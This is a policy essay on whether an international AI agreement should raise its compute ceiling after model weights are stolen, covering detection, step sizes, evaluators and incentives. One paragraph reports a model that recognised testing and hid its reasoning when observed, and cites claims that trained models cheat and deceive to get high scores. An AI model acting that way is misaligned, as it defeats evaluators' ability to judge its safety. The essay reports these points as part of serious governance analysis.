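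| Time to detect and respond | 100,000 hidden chips | 100,000 chips at double speed | 500,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 months | 2.4 | 1.7 | None |
| 12 months | 1.9 | None | None |

For the nearby forbidden level of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, every entry would be "none", because the thief is already only two months away from it. The last column uses the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario. The table assumes a team that already knows how to build the forbidden model. If Plan A's planners are right that a covert project would need more than a decade, much larger steps are safe.

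A step also has to be big enough to be worth taking. In today's race, defenders get four to six months with the best closed models before open-weight models catch up. At the twelvefold yearly growth used earlier, a four-month gap means 2.3 times the effective compute and a six-month gap 3.5 times. With 100,000 hidden chips and a seven-month response, a step the size of the four-month gap only just fits under the limit, and a six-month one would put the lawful cap above the forbidden level.

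Raising the cap in smaller steps doesn't let the parties raise it any higher. Suppose they raise it by 25 per cent at a time and a thief steals the newest model each time. The thief would be 22 months from the distant level before the first step, then 19, 16, 11 and 6 months from it after each successive step. The fourth step breaks the seven-month condition. Small steps give governments more chances to stop, but only finding more of the hidden chips or responding faster would let them go further.

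### Confirming that a theft happened

Someone has to declare a theft before it can trigger a response, and most of the parties who could do so have a stake in the decision. The robbed company may prefer to keep quiet. Its government may want a higher cap and announce a theft on weak evidence, and the accused government will deny it. If both governments have to agree, a government that stole the weights can block a response it dislikes.

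*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and points to banks that have regulators working alongside their staff. The evaluators would mainly check safety practices, but they would also report incidents. After a theft, an evaluator inside the company could give other governments an independent finding on whether the company's access logs support the claim. But Beijing would presumably want to choose its own evaluators, and an American company would be reluctant to let them in.

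*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends reports at regular intervals, whenever training passes a compute threshold, and whenever a worrying capability appears. It also recommends emergency channels and whistleblower protection. The same system could be used to report stolen weights. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the US government's main AI agency, to work with industry to set up an AI Verification Consortium, which would build and deploy verification technology. It also wants intelligence agencies to do more against threats to American AI companies.

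None of this would make a theft as obvious as a missile launch. An online critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because each side has radar that would show an attack, and each side knows the other has it. With AI, the critic says, the warning would come from experts who are known for disagreeing with one another. The critic was describing a dangerous surge in AI development, and a theft would leave even less visible evidence.

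### Who trains the next model, and where

Plan A would not need a new laboratory to move the permitted frontier forward after a theft. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train the stronger models in monitored data centres, and the two governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. A rule called total research transparency would make this workable. Outsiders could see roughly what a company's own researchers see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. The weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers. Governments would look at each other's research and negotiate over anything that seemed dangerous.

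The transparency rule becomes riskier after a theft. RAND warns that leaked algorithmic insights could compress years of AI progress for an adversary. A thief who has the weights and can read how lawful developers improved on them has a fairly good guide to improving his own copy. Lawful developers would limit the damage by advancing mainly with more chips, as the planners prefer.

A second option is a multinational laboratory, often likened to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Several countries would fund and staff it, and only it could train models above the old cap. No company or country would get ahead, and defenders would have one site to protect instead of several. But that site would hold the most capable model weights in the world. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers a single American project and points out that anyone inside with unrestricted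 access could easily copy the weights, even if they took up terabytes. A shared laboratory would add insiders from every member state, perhaps including the state that carried out the first theft.

*Safety Features* also concerns a project led by one government, but some of its advice would suit a joint laboratory. It recommends that the project keep checking whether it is on track to control systems smarter than its staff, and stay able to turn away from rapid development if it is not. A joint laboratory would find the second recommendation hard to follow if it had to produce a new model after every theft.

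### Who may use it

In Plan A, everyone in the world would have access to the new models, but the scenario's consortium wants the public versions to be bad at AI research. A thief would gain less from stealing a public version, although someone with the weights might train the missing skill back in. The full-strength versions would stay in guarded data centres.

Most use would also come under monitoring. According to the same critic, Plan A would allow at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer AI use with a guarantee that nobody keeps a record, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. The critic finds this alarming in an economy that depends on AI for almost everything. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private use.

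Deciding what to do about the thief's own country is harder. Shared access gives it a lawful copy of a better model than the one it stole. Excluding the country would punish the theft, but it would also remove a main benefit of staying in the agreement and require enough certainty about who was responsible to justify excluding it.

### Safety evidence for each step

Plan A's safety case for expert-level models depends mainly on containing them. The network links out of the data centres would be so slow that copying the weights would take decades, guards would search people for drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor the models. A stolen copy would have none of these protections. Moving the permitted frontier forward in response to a theft therefore requires evidence about what the new model could do for a hostile owner who has removed its safeguards, and a model that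 is safe only when contained would not qualify.

Current tests may not be good enough even for models still in their developer's hands. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of a standard method for training models on human feedback, argues in his November lectures that training now produces models that cheat and deceive to get high scores, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He would slow AI development now, until security and governance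 are good enough to brake when it matters.

Finke considers how an agreement could use such evidence to set a rule for raising a compute limit. His council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the limit, but governments might well disagree with its estimates, since they weigh unemployment, misuse and rogue AI differently. The parties could instead give the council a list of unsolved problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, and let the limit rise as researchers solve them. Because the parties would have agreed on the list earlier, they would have less to argue about after a theft.

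### Proposals for pacing the frontier

Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposes three steps. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He says pacing development does not mean halting it, and an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work.

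Amodei's plan treats theft as something to prevent. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he backs restrictions on chips, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. A joint advance could use these evaluators and speed limits, but the plan mainly paces the American frontier and keeps China behind it.

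In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. If developers crossed one, governments would encourage them to move resources to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing is worth its costs, and they want to extend America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power.

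The one proposal that ties theft directly to the next model would hold that model back. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is entirely possible that China is already stealing American weights and has fuller access to the best models than the US government does, though there is no public proof of this. He suggests a law requiring companies to fix the problem before they train anything more powerful. Similarly, the two governments in Plan A resume training only once they are confident that they can protect the weights. Both plans require security before an advance, whereas moving the frontier forward after a theft would allow an advance in response to a security failure.

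### The case for a joint step

The best argument for moving forward together is that it restores some of the months of advance notice defenders lose when a thief has the best lawful model.

Moving the frontier forward together would also reduce the pressure to leave the agreement. Astral Codex Ten describes the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and cites the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, which held for decades but were suspended over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. A government whose best model has just been stolen has a reason to leave and rebuild its lead, but less of one if the agreement lets it lawfully develop a more capable model. Writing about limits in general, Finke argues that governments' views of AI may change quickly, and that they are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them no plausible way out.

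The third advantage is information. Under a freeze, only the thief finds out what a model above the cap can do. If lawful developers build one first, in a monitored data centre, governments learn something about where the danger starts before the covert project gets there, and can correct their estimate of E, the most uncertain number in every formula above. The benefit depends on the lawful developers stopping in time if the results are bad.

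### The case against it

A company that has just lost its weights is a poor choice to look after better ones. Unless it has found and fixed the vulnerability, the new model can be stolen too, and that model is more valuable and closer to the forbidden level. The series of 25 per cent steps shows how quickly the gap to that level shrinks.

A theft rule would also give governments a reason to steal. Let v be what a government gains from the higher cap, p the penalty if others catch it stealing, and q the chance that they do. The rule adds q × (v − p) to the value of the theft. If v is larger than p, better detection makes stealing more attractive, since the cap rises only when the theft is detected. A lagging country that couldn't persuade the others to raise the cap could steal a model and deliberately get caught. To prevent this, the parties would have to set p above v, for example by taking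 away chips, and be sure whom to punish.

Thefts might also be frequent. If each company had an 85 per cent chance of keeping a model for two years, as with the weaker defence considered earlier, three companies facing independent risks would together lose a model about every four years. If the parties doubled the cap after each theft, the second doubling, after about eight years, would raise it to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, beyond the distant forbidden level. The step-size condition would rule out that second doubling, so the parties could respond in this way only once.

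Advancing the permitted frontier also helps people outside the agreement's reach. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, partly because Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too (Rodriguez and Cox). By the same reasoning, advancing the frontier would speed up those who follow it. Stronger lawful models would also add a lot of research labour. When a reader in *Reactions to Plan A* asked about a covert project that jumped ahead with a radically cheaper design, someone replied that such breakthroughs have been rare, but that there would be more reason to worry if far more effort went into looking for them (*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). Expert-level AIs working in public on AI research would supply that effort.

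Advocates of a full halt reject joint advancement mainly because of the safety evidence. According to Finke, the MIRI draft would relax its limits only after an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. A theft brings that consensus no nearer, but it makes waiting more dangerous and so creates pressure to hurry the tests. Hurried tests are least reliable for the models that most need good ones. The halt's advocates seem to be right on this point, at least while testers can't vouch for models already on sale.

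People who want more caution make the same criticism of moderate pacing. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei has to assume, without arguing for it, that careful operation plus some restraint can make the risks very small. Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

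### Whether governments would share the frontier

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest so far. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a second-hand account by Alberto, reports that Trump refused a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set politics and self-interest aside. Kokotajlo told the columnist that his group had aimed at careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped others would build something more compelling on it, which doesn't answer the doubt about the leaders.

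The critic quoted earlier also objects that Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's data centres but offers hardly any procedure for deciding what to permit. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about a risky training method, the American president telephones Xi Jinping and the two threaten each other until Xi accepts a mutual ban. A dispute over a theft, and over the step that should follow it, would presumably go the same way. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to expose their economies on those terms, and doubts that Beijing would accept any tie-breaking rule that Washington would. A co-author of the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still considered transparency with improvised bargaining a significant improvement on the present. That is a fair comparison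 with having no agreement, but it does not help much with a rule that has to work in the weeks after one party has stolen from the other.

The critic also doubts that China would think it needed a deal, since the American lead in AI is only about eight months and China leads in many other industries. The author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thinks the United States would then have more, because whichever party is falling behind wants a deal most. A successful theft would likewise give the United States more to gain from limits on China, while China would have less need of shared access because it would already have the stolen weights.

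Another commenter argued that any plan that spreads access widely has a similar version that doesn't, and that the companies and governments in charge would always prefer that version. If so, joint advancement might end with two governments sharing the best models and nobody else having them.

### A steady schedule or a step after each theft

Plan A's ceiling rises until 2035 and then stays fixed until 2040. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the parties relax it in 2040 only if they have confirmed that the next models are safe. A rule that raises the ceiling after a theft would matter only for a model stolen during the pause, since the ceiling would rise past earlier ones anyway. But raising it during the pause would allow models that surpass human experts, which the pause exists to postpone, so the rule would matter most when an advance was most dangerous.

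A fixed schedule also has faults. Finke notes that developers who expect a limit to lapse will prepare for the date, and that interested parties will concentrate their lobbying on it. But everyone knows when it ends, earlier treaties offer good precedents, and nobody can bring the date forward by theft. He gives the most weight to a condition's accuracy, meaning whether it shows that the risks have been dealt with, even when people are trying to meet it for other reasons. A theft is a very inaccurate condition, since it shows only that someone's security was weak. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for safe development. Withdrawal would be allowed in extraordinary circumstances.

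A steady schedule with a safety and security test at each step therefore looks better than advancing in response to thefts. After a theft, the parties could still repeat the security test before the next step and recalculate that step's size as if the thief would get the new model as well. During the pause, governments could use the expert-level AIs in their guarded data centres to repair software and search for the hidden cluster. The thief has the same model but, with 100,000 chips, can run far fewer copies of it.
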